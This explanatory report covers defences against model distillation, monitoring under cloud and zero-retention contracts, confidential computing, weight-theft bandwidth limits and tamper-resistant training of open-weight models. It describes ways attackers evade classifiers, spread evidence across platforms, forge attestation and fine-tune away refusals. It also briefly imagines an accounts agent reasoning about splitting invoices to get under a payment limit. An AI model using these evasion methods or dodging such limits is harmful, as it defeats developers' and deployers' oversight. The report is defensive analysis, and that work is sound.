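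The accounts are then almost certainly connected, but the connection may be innocent. An accounting firm could pay for 200 employees with one card and give them all the same template, so investigators have to look at the requests themselves. The firm's questions would probably follow its clients' business, with a rush at the end of the quarter, whereas someone copying the model would cover a skill systematically and send far more requests than the firm could use.

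In a joint advisory, NSA, CISA and the FBI recommend that developers compare each subscription's price with its use and look for new accounts that immediately use as much as they can. CyberInsider lists further signs from the advisory, including automated activity around the clock and one account in use from many network addresses. Each of these signs also fits some honest customers. For example, a programmer who buys a subscription on Friday and leaves a coding agent running all weekend would match at least two.

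Anthropic has also tightened its checks on people who apply for educational accounts, security research programmes and startup offers, because copiers most often used these to set up fraudulent accounts. The checks make such accounts harder to open, but students and small companies now have to prove more than a large company with a contract does.

Because copiers use several developers and resellers at once, Anthropic shares technical indicators, such as network addresses, with other AI developers, cloud providers and the authorities. The agencies want companies to routinely compare these indicators, including with services that offer many developers' models through one interface.

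Shared indicators lose their value when copiers change addresses or payment cards, and sharing them can also spread mistakes. If one developer wrongly lists an honest company's address and three others act on it automatically, the company could lose access to four providers in a day. A shared indicator is a good reason to investigate an account, but it isn't enough on its own to justify a ban.

### What Anthropic's October figures measure

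On 12 October 2026, Anthropic said early evidence suggested that its new methods had cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. The Reuters report carried by Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), quotes a more specific version of the claim, that the number of extracted reasoning tokens is "10 to 100 times lower than it was before".

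According to 许, Anthropic credits three layers of defence. The first is the binding of thinking blocks. The second is a two-stage classifier that looks for attempts to extract reasoning, with a false-positive rate below 0.1%. The third makes repeated attempts expensive through stricter usage limits and charges for blocked requests. Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, some less than two hours after they began an attack.

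A fast ban greatly reduces how much a copier can collect from each account. At the daily peak of Alibaba's campaign, the average account sent about 860 requests a day, or roughly 72 in two hours. At that rate, it would have sent almost 26,000 in a month. If every account were banned within two hours, the copier would need about 360 times as many accounts to collect the same amount. But Anthropic reports this speed for only some accounts, and it measures the time from the start of the attack, which it can know only for attacks it has found.

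The 90 to 99% figure has the same weakness. Suppose copiers extracted 100 units of reasoning before the new defences and Anthropic recognised 90 of them. Afterwards it recognises only 5, an apparent fall of 94%. If copiers have learned to hide better and Anthropic now recognises just 30% of what they take, the true amount is about 17 units. The real fall would then be 83%, which is still a large improvement.

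The range is also wide. Lambert estimates 150 to 400 billion tokens for the earlier campaigns. A 90% cut would leave 15 to 40 billion, which could still be a full training set, while a 99% cut would leave 1.5 to 4 billion. The comparison is rough because Lambert's estimate covers whole exchanges, not only reasoning.

A fall in extracted reasoning also doesn't show how good the next student model will be, because the copier may train on Claude's ordinary answers instead, reuse traces it collected earlier, or go to another developer. Anthropic urges other developers and platforms to build similar defences, because it says attackers will otherwise switch to less protected models.

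Distillation is probably more common than weapons research, so a larger share of the distillation flags should be correct. At this false-positive rate, if 1% of requests were extraction attempts and the classifier caught 90% of them, about nine in ten flags would be correct.

Anthropic also says that it has given up meaningful revenue by turning away distillers' paid traffic, which amounted to trillions of tokens. A developer that did nothing would keep the income from distillers in the short run and save the cost of the defences, so some companies may not follow Anthropic's advice.

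### Answers that teach a student less

A developer that shows its model's reasoning can try to make that reasoning poor training data for other models. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani et al., 2025) does this by changing how the teacher model picks each token. The teacher usually has several acceptable next tokens, and the method favours those that would most harm the performance of a student model trained on the output.

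The developer can't see the copier's student, so it uses a small model of its own, the proxy student, as a stand-in. The teacher then picks the next token v with probability

q(v) = (1/Z) · exp( log p_T(v) / τ + λ · Δ(v) ),

where

Δ(v) = [ log p(v; θ_P + εg) − log p(v; θ_P) ] / ε.

In the first line, p_T(v) is the probability the teacher would ordinarily give v after the text so far, and τ is the temperature. The new term, Δ(v), estimates how much worse a student would become by training on v. The developer sets its weight, λ. At λ = 0 the teacher generates text as usual, and at higher values it more often produces tokens that are less likely but more harmful to a student. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

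The second line makes the estimate practical to compute. The proxy's weights are θ_P, and g is the direction in which a small change to those weights most increases the proxy's errors on a set of problems. The developer computes g once, in advance, then makes a slightly worse copy of the proxy by moving the weights a small distance, ε, in that direction. If the worse copy gives a token a higher probability than the ordinary proxy does, learning to write that token pushes a student towards worse performance, and Δ(v) is positive. For each new token, the developer only has to run the two small models and compare their probabilities.

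Suppose a teacher model is explaining how to total two invoices and has written "First we". For simplicity, the next word can be only one of three, the temperature is 1 and ε is 0.1.

| Next word | Teacher | Proxy | Worse proxy | Δ | New probability, λ = 0.5 | New probability, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| add | 60% | 60% | 55% | −0.87 | 36% | 17% |
| combine | 35% | 30% | 33% | 0.95 | 52% | 62% |
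| multiply | 5% | 10% | 12% | 1.82 | 12% | 21% |

For "combine", Δ is ln(0.33/0.30)/0.1, or about 0.95. With λ at 0.5, "combine" becomes the most likely word, which makes no difference to a customer. But the chance of the wrong word, "multiply", rises from 5% to 12%, and to 21% with λ at 1. The developer has to find a value of λ that hurts the student without misleading the customer too often.

Savani and colleagues tested the method on two sets of mathematics problems, MATH and GSM8K. In a talk, also titled *Antidistillation Sampling*, Kolter, one of the researchers, gives results for a setting where the teacher solved 80% of the problems. Students trained on its altered traces solved about 45%, compared with 62% for students of a teacher that used ordinary sampling. Both teachers were equally accurate, so the 17-point gap isn't simply the result of a worse teacher. For the same reason,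 the comparison doesn't show how much accuracy customers would lose if a developer switched the method on.

The altered traces mostly looked reasonable, but some contained strange fragments, such as computer codes in a problem about schoolchildren's money. Kolter expects copiers could get around the method by filtering the traces. Customers who read the reasoning to check the model's work would also see these fragments.

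The method also works poorly when the developer hides the model's reasoning, because that leaves much less text to alter without making the answer wrong. A long explanation has hundreds of places where the wording can change harmlessly, but a tool call to pay $2,310 to supplier 4417 has almost none.

### Marks that pass to the student

A developer that fails to prevent copying may still want to prove that it happened, using better evidence than a student model that calls itself Claude. A watermark, which is a statistical pattern the developer deliberately puts into the model's text, could provide that evidence.

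In a well-known design from 2023 by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, a secret key and the preceding text divide the possible next tokens into a "green" and a "red" group. The groups change at every position, and the model slightly favours green. A reader notices nothing, but anyone with the key can count the green tokens. If a share γ of all tokens is green by chance, and a text of n tokens contains G green ones, the test computes

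z = (G − γn) / √( nγ(1 − γ) ),

which measures how far the count exceeds chance, in units of its normal variation.

A student that trains on this text may pick up a slight preference for the same tokens. Suppose half of all tokens are green by chance, and the student writes 51% green. In 1,000 tokens that is an excess of 10, for a z of about 0.6, which could easily be chance. In 100,000 tokens the excess is 1,000 and z is about 6.3, which would happen by chance less than once in a billion tries. The tester has to leave out repeated phrases, because the calculation assumes that each token is independent.

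Sander and colleagues showed in 2024 that they could detect with high confidence that a student had trained on watermarked instructions and answers, even when only 5% of its training text was watermarked. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, a 2026 paper by Xu and colleagues, refines the idea by using a proxy student to choose the tokens that should make the watermark easiest to detect after training. The developer can then alter less text for the same strength of evidence.

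A positive test shows that marked text reached the student, but it doesn't show that the student's developer obtained the text by fraud. Customers publish a model's answers on websites and in software, and a competitor may collect them there without opening an account. The original model's developer could narrow down the source by using a separate key for each group of suspicious accounts. If the mark for one group later appeared in a competitor's model, the text probably came from that group. The evidence would be strongest if the original developer had recorded the key and the accounts before the competitor released its model.

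Watermarks are weakest in program code, where copiers have been most active. A misplaced bracket can break code, so the model has little choice about the next token and there is less room for a pattern. A copier can also have another model rewrite the text, and later training on other material may weaken the watermark. Detecting the watermark in a student model also takes a lot of that model's output, which is easy to get if the model is open-weight but harder if its owner keeps it private.

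Even a perfect mark would reveal copying only after it had happened. It could still support a lawsuit or sanctions, and outsiders could use it to check an accusation without reading customers' private conversations, as they would have to do with the developers' own logs.

### Testing against a copier who adapts

Libon and colleagues pointed out in June 2026 that results for any of these defences depend on how much money and access the test gives the attacker. Suppose a student model scores 45% after training on 2,000 traces and gains 5 points each time the number of traces doubles, so it scores 55% with 8,000. If a defence makes each trace a quarter as useful, the student's score in a test with 8,000 traces falls to 45%, and the defence appears to remove 10 points. An attacker who can afford 32,000 traces still reaches 55%.

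In this example, the defence multiplies the copier's costs by four. That may be enough to deter a small company but make no difference to a large one, whose main expense is something else. The calculation also depends on altered traces being merely less useful. If training on them caused errors that more data couldn't correct, a larger budget would help the copier less.

An attacker's access matters as much as its budget. The attacker may see full traces, summaries or only answers. It may know which defence the developer uses and have some clean traces from before the developer switched it on. It may also have other teachers. If a student could score 50% by learning from a free open-weight teacher, the attacker can still get a 50% student even when the defence limits the student to 45% on the protected teacher's answers.

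A copier can also change its training once it notices the defence. *The Distillation Game*, a paper from May 2026, concerns this kind of adaptive student. A defence D should therefore get the score

max S(D, A), taken over every training method A that the copier can afford,

where S is the student's resulting ability. The developer looks for the defence that makes this maximum as low as possible while keeping the model useful for customers. Testing one fixed method gives only a lower limit on what a copier could achieve. In Kolter's example, if a simple filter brought the student from 45% back to 58%, the protection would shrink from 17 points to 4.

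Many tests also stop too early in the student's training. Javaheri and colleagues found in September 2026 that distillation defences weaken after reinforcement learning. This makes sense if imitation mainly gives the student a starting point. Once the student can attempt problems and learn from which attempts succeed, it may repair much of the damage from poor examples. Defences could still make that repair slower and more expensive, which matters to a company short of computing power. But accuracy measured right after imitation probably overstates how well a defence works, since serious competitors now routinely use reinforcement learning.

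Hiding and detection need tests of this kind as much as altered answers do. OpenAI's 0.2% would be more informative if outside testers had weeks to develop new attacks, and Anthropic's 90 to 99% would be more informative with an estimate of what its detectors miss. A developer could estimate this by running secret campaigns against itself and counting how many exchanges its staff collect before the system stops them.

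### What honest customers give up

Customers pay for reasoning tokens that they can't read. O'Shei objects that customers need this text to trace what an agent did, and that it often contains the first sign that an agent is going wrong. If the accounts agent began to reason about splitting invoices to get under a limit, the full trace might reveal this before the first payment, but a summary might leave it out.

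The objection is strong for agents that can do serious damage, but weaker where the deployer has fixed limits, because the bank's daily cap applies regardless of the model's reasoning. The developer can still monitor the full reasoning, but it doesn't know the manufacturer's suppliers or rules. A possible compromise would be to give full traces to verified deployers with a demonstrated need, as with the access programmes for biologists, although this would make stolen accounts more valuable.

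Binding thinking blocks also breaks some legitimate software. Long-running agents often replace old messages with a summary to save space, and Anthropic thinks this is probably the most common reason customers have to change their programs. Other agents insert reminders into earlier text or change the list of tools partway through a task. All of these edits now fail the context check. Customers can let the API drop the affected blocks, but Claude then loses its earlier reasoning and may write many more tokens to make up for it, so Anthropic recommends this only as a stopgap.

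Anthropic offers its own features for summarising old messages and changing which tools are available, and people who use products such as Claude Code don't need to do anything. Leaving earlier text unchanged can also save money, because the API can more often reuse its work on that text.

Encrypted reasoning makes private information harder to delete. If the clerk pastes a password into a conversation, the manufacturer has to remove that message and every thinking block after the password first appears, because the encrypted reasoning may repeat the password where nobody can see it.

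Since 24 September 2026, Anthropic has again charged for requests that its safeguards block, as long as the safeguard's false-positive rate is below 0.1%. If a blocked request costs two cents, a copier pays $20,000 for a million blocked requests, while an honest customer who sends 1,000 requests a day pays about two cents a day for mistakes. This is still somewhat unfair, because the mistakes probably fall repeatedly on the same people, such as researchers who study how models reason, who may also run into the stricter usage limits. If a copier uses a stolen API key, the key's owner may be charged.

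The joint advisory goes further and recommends that developers subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers to make the copied data less useful. CyberInsider describes this as advice for cases where the developer is highly confident. That restriction is essential, but even a good detector makes mistakes. Suppose 2,000 of a developer's million accounts belong to distillers, and its detector flags 95% of those accounts and 0.1% of the honest ones. The developer would secretly give worse answers to 1,900 distillers and 998 honest customers.

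An honest customer who gets a refusal can complain, which helps the developer correct its filter, but one who gets a subtly worse answer may never find out. If the accounts agent started misreading contract terms, the manufacturer would blame the model or its own software, and the developer would never learn that it had flagged the wrong account.

The advisory reports that copiers run quality checks to detect such countermeasures, whereas few ordinary businesses test whether their provider is deliberately misleading them. The secret penalty could therefore do more harm to customers flagged by mistake than to the copiers it is meant for. A visible refusal, a lower usage limit or a request for proof of identity would reveal more about the detector, but honest customers could still trust the answers they receive.

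## Models running where the developer cannot watch

A developer can question or ban a suspected distiller only while it can see the requests and cut off the answers. Many deployers reach a model through another company's cloud, where someone other than the developer may keep the records. Others have contracts under which nobody keeps their conversations, or run the model in their own data centre. Someone who steals the weights, or downloads them after an open release, can run the model without the developer's involvement.

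| Setting | Live classifiers | Account history | Bans | Updates and withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another company's cloud | Yes | Yes, though the cloud platform may hold it | Yes | Yes |
| Zero-retention contract | Yes, on each request | No, unless software can check records that the customer keeps | Yes, on less evidence | Yes |
| Customer's own hardware, with encrypted weights | Only if the developer builds them into the approved software | Only the customer has it | Only by withholding the key | Only when the machine needs a new key or the customer installs an update |
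| Stolen weights | No | No | No | No |
| Openly released weights | Only if whoever runs the model adds them | Only with whoever runs the model | No | The developer can release a new version, but old copies remain |

The deployer's own limits on tools, such as the bank's daily payment cap, work in every setting where an honest deployer runs the model.

### Another company's cloud

Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists the models under the company's 30-day storage rule, currently the Fable and Mythos models. The platforms apply the rule in different ways and have different rules for other developers' models. The table combines Anthropic's rule with the terms of OpenAI, Microsoft and Google Cloud, and with AWS's *Data retention* and *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. Bedrock is Amazon's service for running AI models, and Foundry is Microsoft's.

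| Model and platform | Who monitors | What they store | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable, from Anthropic | Anthropic | Everything, for 30 days | Temporary zero retention for eligible businesses |
| Claude Fable, on Bedrock | AWS | Everything, for up to 30 days | Zero retention for eligible businesses until 31 December 2026 |
| Claude Fable, on Foundry | Anthropic | Everything, for 30 days | Temporary zero retention for eligible businesses |
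| OpenAI's models, from OpenAI | OpenAI | Logs that may include prompts and answers, for up to 30 days | Approved customers can keep their content out of the logs |
| OpenAI's closed models, on Bedrock | AWS | Flagged traffic, for up to 30 days | Zero retention for eligible customers |
| OpenAI's models, on Foundry | Microsoft | A sample of suspicious prompts and answers | Approved customers can switch off storage and human review |
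| Claude Fable and OpenAI's Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna models, on Google Cloud | Google and the model's developer | Everything, for up to 30 days | Zero retention if the developer approves |
| Most Gemini models, on Google Cloud | Google | Prompts from suspicious activity, for up to 90 days | Customers with a master agreement are exempt by default |

When the platform keeps the logs, the developer can't see part of its model's traffic. AWS stores Fable's prompts and answers without passing them to Anthropic, and lets its own staff review the flagged ones. An attacker who split a project between Bedrock, Google Cloud and Anthropic's own service could leave a third of the evidence with each. The companies can exchange network addresses and payment details, but none of them could read the whole project.

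Google's terms are harder to interpret. Its abuse monitoring page says customers must share their Fable 5 data with Anthropic, while Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says the data stays in Google's cloud. A hospital or bank would want written clarification before sending confidential data.

On Microsoft's platform, whether the developer can monitor use depends on the model. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models itself, and OpenAI never sees customers' prompts. But Anthropic runs Claude there and is responsible for processing the data, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic may review flagged content outside Microsoft's cloud, and quotes a consultant whose client, a large Dutch bank, doesn't allow Claude on the platform because of the data handling.

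Developers can still withdraw a model from someone else's cloud. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out, AWS announced that Anthropic had asked it to revoke all users' access to both, as InfoQ (2026) reports. Anthropic cited a US government directive on export controls. Fable 5 has since returned to Bedrock. The episode is reassuring for safety because a developer could also pull a model that turned out to be dangerous, but it also shows a risk to customers. A company whose invoices depended on Fable 5 would have had to switch models that day, and Virtualization Review (2026) took the episode as evidence that access to a frontier model can be fragile.

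### Zero-retention contracts

Under a zero-retention contract, the company running the model doesn't keep the prompt or the answer after processing a request. Banks, hospitals and law firms often ask for this because they owe their clients confidentiality. Live classifiers still check every request, and the developer can close the account, but the developer can't look back at earlier conversations.

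Anthropic gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one will work. If each variation has an independent 1% chance, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

A developer that looks at each request separately treats the 300th the same as the first. It could catch this attacker by counting blocked requests without storing their text, but a count wouldn't reveal a project split across sessions, like the rocket software in Yemen.

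The developer also loses business by retaining data. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review* (2026) reports that Microsoft limited its own employees' use of the model while its lawyers studied the 30-day retention rule. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* quotes Anthropic as admitting that the rule "will be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention".

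OpenAI and Anthropic have both designed a compromise in which software searches stored conversations that the developer's staff can't read. In OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, the conversations stay on infrastructure that the customer controls, according to *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). OpenAI was also developing an option to store them itself, encrypted with the customer's keys. If the software finds a pattern of misuse, OpenAI learns the type and severity of the activity but doesn't see the text. It can restrict the account on that basis. A customer who thinks the alert is wrong can share the conversation in an appeal.

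Anthropic's version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, can keep the monitoring data in the customer's own cloud account and sends alerts directly to the customer's staff, according to *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. This should work well against a rogue employee or a thief with a stolen API key, because the customer wants to catch them and knows what its accounts should be doing. It would work badly if the customer were a shell company like the one MiniMax set up, since the alert would go to the culprit. OpenAI seems better placed in that case because it also receives a signal, whereas Anthropic's announcement mentions alerts only to the customer. Anthropic therefore has to be more careful about which customers it admits.

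The programme is arriving in phases. Until it is ready, eligible businesses can use Fable with zero retention, but Anthropic's live classifiers and usage rules still apply, and Anthropic can end the arrangement if it finds misuse.

Zero retention has other exceptions. After giving a customer written notice, OpenAI can make a model ineligible for zero retention for that customer. It may then keep the customer's content in encrypted logs that no person reads unless the law requires it. If it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, it may instead keep flagged content and have staff review it. Whatever the contract says, OpenAI also keeps images for manual review if they may show child sexual abuse. Microsoft allows customers to apply for changes to its abuse monitoring only if they have a dedicated account team or are in an eligible programme, and it may set stricter conditions for some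 advanced models.

### Customer hardware and confidential computing

Some organisations can't send their data to any outside cloud. Google offers Gemini for customers' own data centres, including sites with no internet connection, according to NVIDIA, whose chips run it. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists a similar arrangement between Dell and SpaceXAI. The developer has to put its weights on someone else's machine, and the owner can ordinarily read everything on it.

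Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. NVIDIA and the security company Fortanix describe essentially the same sequence:

1. The developer encrypts the weights before they leave its systems. A separate key service holds the key.
2. The customer's machine sets aside protected memory, which the operating system and the machine's administrators can't read.
3. The processors produce a signed report that identifies the chips and the exact software they have loaded. Engineers call this step attestation.
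4. The key service checks that the chips are genuine and that every part of the software matches the version the developer approved.
5. If both checks pass, the key service sends the key into the protected memory. The machine decrypts the weights there and starts the model.

The software check can also stop the customer from removing a classifier. If the developer includes one in the approved software, removing it would change the report, and the key service would then withhold the key. But the developer sees neither the prompts nor the answers, so nobody outside the customer's organisation would notice repeated attempts to get past the classifier.

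Encrypting the weights also doesn't stop distillation, because the customer has to be able to read the answers. A server that generates 5,000 tokens a second would produce 432 million a day. In about 46 days it would reach 20 billion, the size of the Olmo 3 training set that Lambert used for comparison. The developer could build a rate limit into the approved software, but it would also restrict customers with a lot of legitimate work.

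A ban takes effect only when the machine next needs a key. If the key service requires a new check every week, a banned customer could keep using the model for up to seven days. A site with no outside connection would need a local key service, which the developer couldn't switch off remotely. Updates depend on the contract. Dell Technologies describes Gemini on its hardware as a managed service, with ongoing updates from Google.

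Confidential computing is weaker against someone who can open the server. In October 2025, academic researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that used physical access to extract secret keys from machines with Intel's and AMD's protections. With those keys, they could forge the proof that a machine was trustworthy. A customer with its own data centre has this kind of access, so the developer also needs locked equipment, inspections or a customer it trusts. Support for the technology is also uneven. elsiejang1 points out in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google and NVIDIA, that Google's own chips didn't yet support confidential computing, and that the weights are only as secure as the least secure place they run.

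### Stolen weights and limits on outbound data

A thief with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's filters and fine-tune it to stop refusing. The thief still needs a lot of advanced hardware and won't get the developer's later improvements. But the developer can't ban the thief or see what they do.

The size of the weights helps the developer. A model with 2 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Copying it out over a network takes

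time = size in bits / bandwidth in bits per second.

At 100 megabits per second, the transfer would take 160,000 seconds, or almost two days. The table compares this with the times under other limits and the times for a thief who first compresses the weights to half their size, which somewhat reduces the model's quality.

| Limit on all outbound traffic | 2 terabytes | Compressed to 1 terabyte |
|---|---|---|
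| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 1.9 days | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 9.3 days |

Security staff have almost no time to react to a theft that takes half an hour, but they have a good chance of noticing one that takes two weeks. The limit has to cover the whole site, because otherwise a thief could use several connections at once.

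The limit on outgoing data has to leave room for the answers the site sends to customers. If a data centre writes a million tokens a second at about four bytes each, it sends 32 megabits per second. A limit of 40 would leave 8 for a thief, who would need about 23 days to copy 2 terabytes. The limit can be this low only because text is small. A site that also sends images and video would need a much higher limit, and a site used only for training could have a lower one. No such limit would stop someone from carrying the data out on a disk.

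Anthropic adopted limits on outbound bandwidth in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter security standard. It described more than 100 controls, including one that requires a second person to authorise access to the weights. The standard was meant to stop most attackers, but not sophisticated insiders or state programmes that target Anthropic specifically. OpenAI's April 2025 framework requires strong security for any model it classes as highly capable in a dangerous field. Google DeepMind's framework recommends a level of security for each dangerous ability, with higher levels for models that could accelerate AI research.

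Companies set these standards themselves, and the standards don't cover the most capable attackers. In 2024, researchers at RAND, an American research institute, defined five levels of security for model weights and concluded that no AI developer could yet reach the fifth, which is meant to withstand the most capable states. Anthropic decided to delay its next model partly to improve the security of its weights, which suggests that it doesn't consider its current protection sufficient for that model.

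### Training a model to resist tampering

A developer that releases a model's weights has to put any lasting protection into the weights themselves. Tamirisa and colleagues proposed a way to do this, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) describe in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* as training against simulated attackers.

Suppose two versions of a model both refuse 99% of harmful requests. After a short burst of harmful fine-tuning, the first refuses 20% and the second 80%. Ordinary safety training would not favor either version, because it optimizes only the model's behavior before the attack. TAR would favor the second because it optimizes how the model behaves after the attack.

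Its objective therefore has two levels. At the inner level, a simulated attacker starts from the developer's weights θ and fine-tunes a copy for a few steps, which produces new weights a(θ). At the outer level, the developer looks for the original weights that make this total as small as possible:

E[ L_TR(a(θ)) ] + λ · L_retain(θ).

E is the average over simulated attacks, a. L_TR measures how strongly the attacked copy prefers harmful answers to refusals. L_retain measures how much of its ordinary ability the original model has lost, and λ sets how much that loss counts. In each round, the training software attacks a copy, measures the damage, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would do less damage. This takes much more computation than ordinary safety training because every adjustment requires a simulated attack.

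The simulated attacks have to be short to limit computing costs, but a real attacker can continue for as long as they like. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) examined 15 defences against harmful fine-tuning, including TAR, and found that all of them rely on narrow assumptions about the attacker. For example, some protect only against small changes to the weights, while others try to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model's general abilities, leaving the attacker with a useless model.

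The researchers tested six of the defences, though not TAR, on four open-weight models. They ran the same kind of attack at three intensities, and for longer than developers of such defences usually do. In all 72 runs, the protected model ended up more harmful than it was at release. Its harmfulness score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by an average of 0.372. In the worst case, the protected versions of Llama 3.1 scored within 0.013 of the unprotected one after the attack.

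One defence did keep harmfulness low on one model throughout, and several attacks succeeded only by making the model less capable. Delaying an attacker who has little money or skill also has some value. But anyone who releases weights has to expect that at least one person will keep attacking the model, and that person can share the modified model.

Kuo and colleagues found a more basic problem by attacking models protected by TAR and another defence, SEAM, without fine-tuning them. The figures below are for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one set of harmful requests.

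| Protection | Harmful answers before the attack | After the strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 13% | 86% |
| SEAM | 2% | 73% |
| TAR | 5% | 28% |

TAR helped considerably, but the model still gave more than five times as many harmful answers as before. Kuo and colleagues added a simulation of one of these attacks to the training, which reduced success rates by 10–20%. They attribute the results to harmful knowledge that the model keeps from its first stage of training. The defences make this knowledge harder to reach, but an attacker needs only one route that the training didn't cover.

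### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer can instead remove dangerous material from the text before training a model on it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers did this for knowledge related to biological weapons. A keyword filter that takes little compute flagged suspicious documents, and a classifier then decided which to remove. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on the filtered text.

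The filtered models resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as models with earlier defences could withstand. The researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

A model that never learned the material resists fine-tuning for longer because the attacker has to find the material and teach it to the model. The ten examples that removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals only had to change its behaviour. Three hundred million tokens is roughly the length of 3,000 books, and someone who can collect and judge that much specialist text probably needs the model's help less than a novice does.

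Filtering has limits. The filtered models could still use dangerous information in the prompt, for example from a search engine, so the protection is weaker for an agent with internet access. The models were also far smaller than frontier models, and a very capable model might work out some of the missing facts from general biology. The method suits rare, specific knowledge better than skills like hacking, which rely on the same understanding of software as programming. Legitimate specialists can't get the knowledge from the model either, and the developer can't restore it for verified biologists as easily as it can relax a classifier.

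### The dispute over open release

Kuo and colleagues list customisation, private use and open research among the benefits of open weights. Their own open research depended on access to the weights because they needed to change the models' internal calculations, which ordinary customers of a closed model cannot do. Zloczower's tests also required the weights. Without such work, developers might still believe that their protections last.

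Open weights would give the manufacturer with the accounts agent more privacy, because it could process its invoices without sending them to an AI company or accepting a 30-day rule. Nobody could withdraw the model as Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June. Open weights also let many companies offer the same model, which limits what each can charge.

Supporters argue that defenders need open models too. Futurum Group's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Bets Open Models Beat Closed Ones* reports that NVIDIA and more than 35 other companies have formed an alliance to build open AI tools for cyber defence. Supporters cite the Hugging Face break-in, where an open-weight model succeeded after closed tools had failed. In July, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published an open letter supporting open weights, which about 25 companies signed. NVIDIA has a commercial interest in open weights because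 it sells the chips that people need to run their own models. Anthropic and OpenAI, which joined neither effort, earn money from closed models.

The main argument against open release is that nobody can undo it. When Anthropic discovers a new jailbreak, it can retrain a classifier and protect every user of the model. If someone finds a dangerous use for an open-weight model, its developer can publish a safer version, but people who want the dangerous one can keep using their copies. Open models may get little monitoring even when they run in a large company's cloud. AWS exempts OpenAI's open-weight models from the storage rules it applies to OpenAI's closed models, and Google Cloud turns off prompt logging for open models by default. More logging would achieve little, because an abuser could download the model and run it elsewhere.

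The danger a release adds depends partly on what people can already get. In October 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. The strongest open-weight models now come from China and are still some months behind. An American developer that keeps its weights closed therefore can't keep an ability out of circulation for long, although it can decide not to be the first to release it.

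A developer can also test the worst case before it publishes the weights. In 2025, before releasing its gpt-oss models, OpenAI removed the larger one's refusals and fine-tuned it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The result was less capable than OpenAI's closed model o3. This kind of test is a better basis for deciding whether to publish than measuring how often the released version refuses, because it measures what the model can do once someone removes the safeguards. It can still underestimate the danger, since people may find better training methods or build better tools around the same weights years later.

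On this evidence, open release seems reasonable for a model whose worst-case abilities are already available elsewhere, but it is much harder to justify for the first model to reach a dangerous level. If Anthropic had published the weights of Mythos Preview in April, criminals would have had the model at the same time as the companies using it to fix their software. Keeping it closed probably gave those companies a head start of several months.
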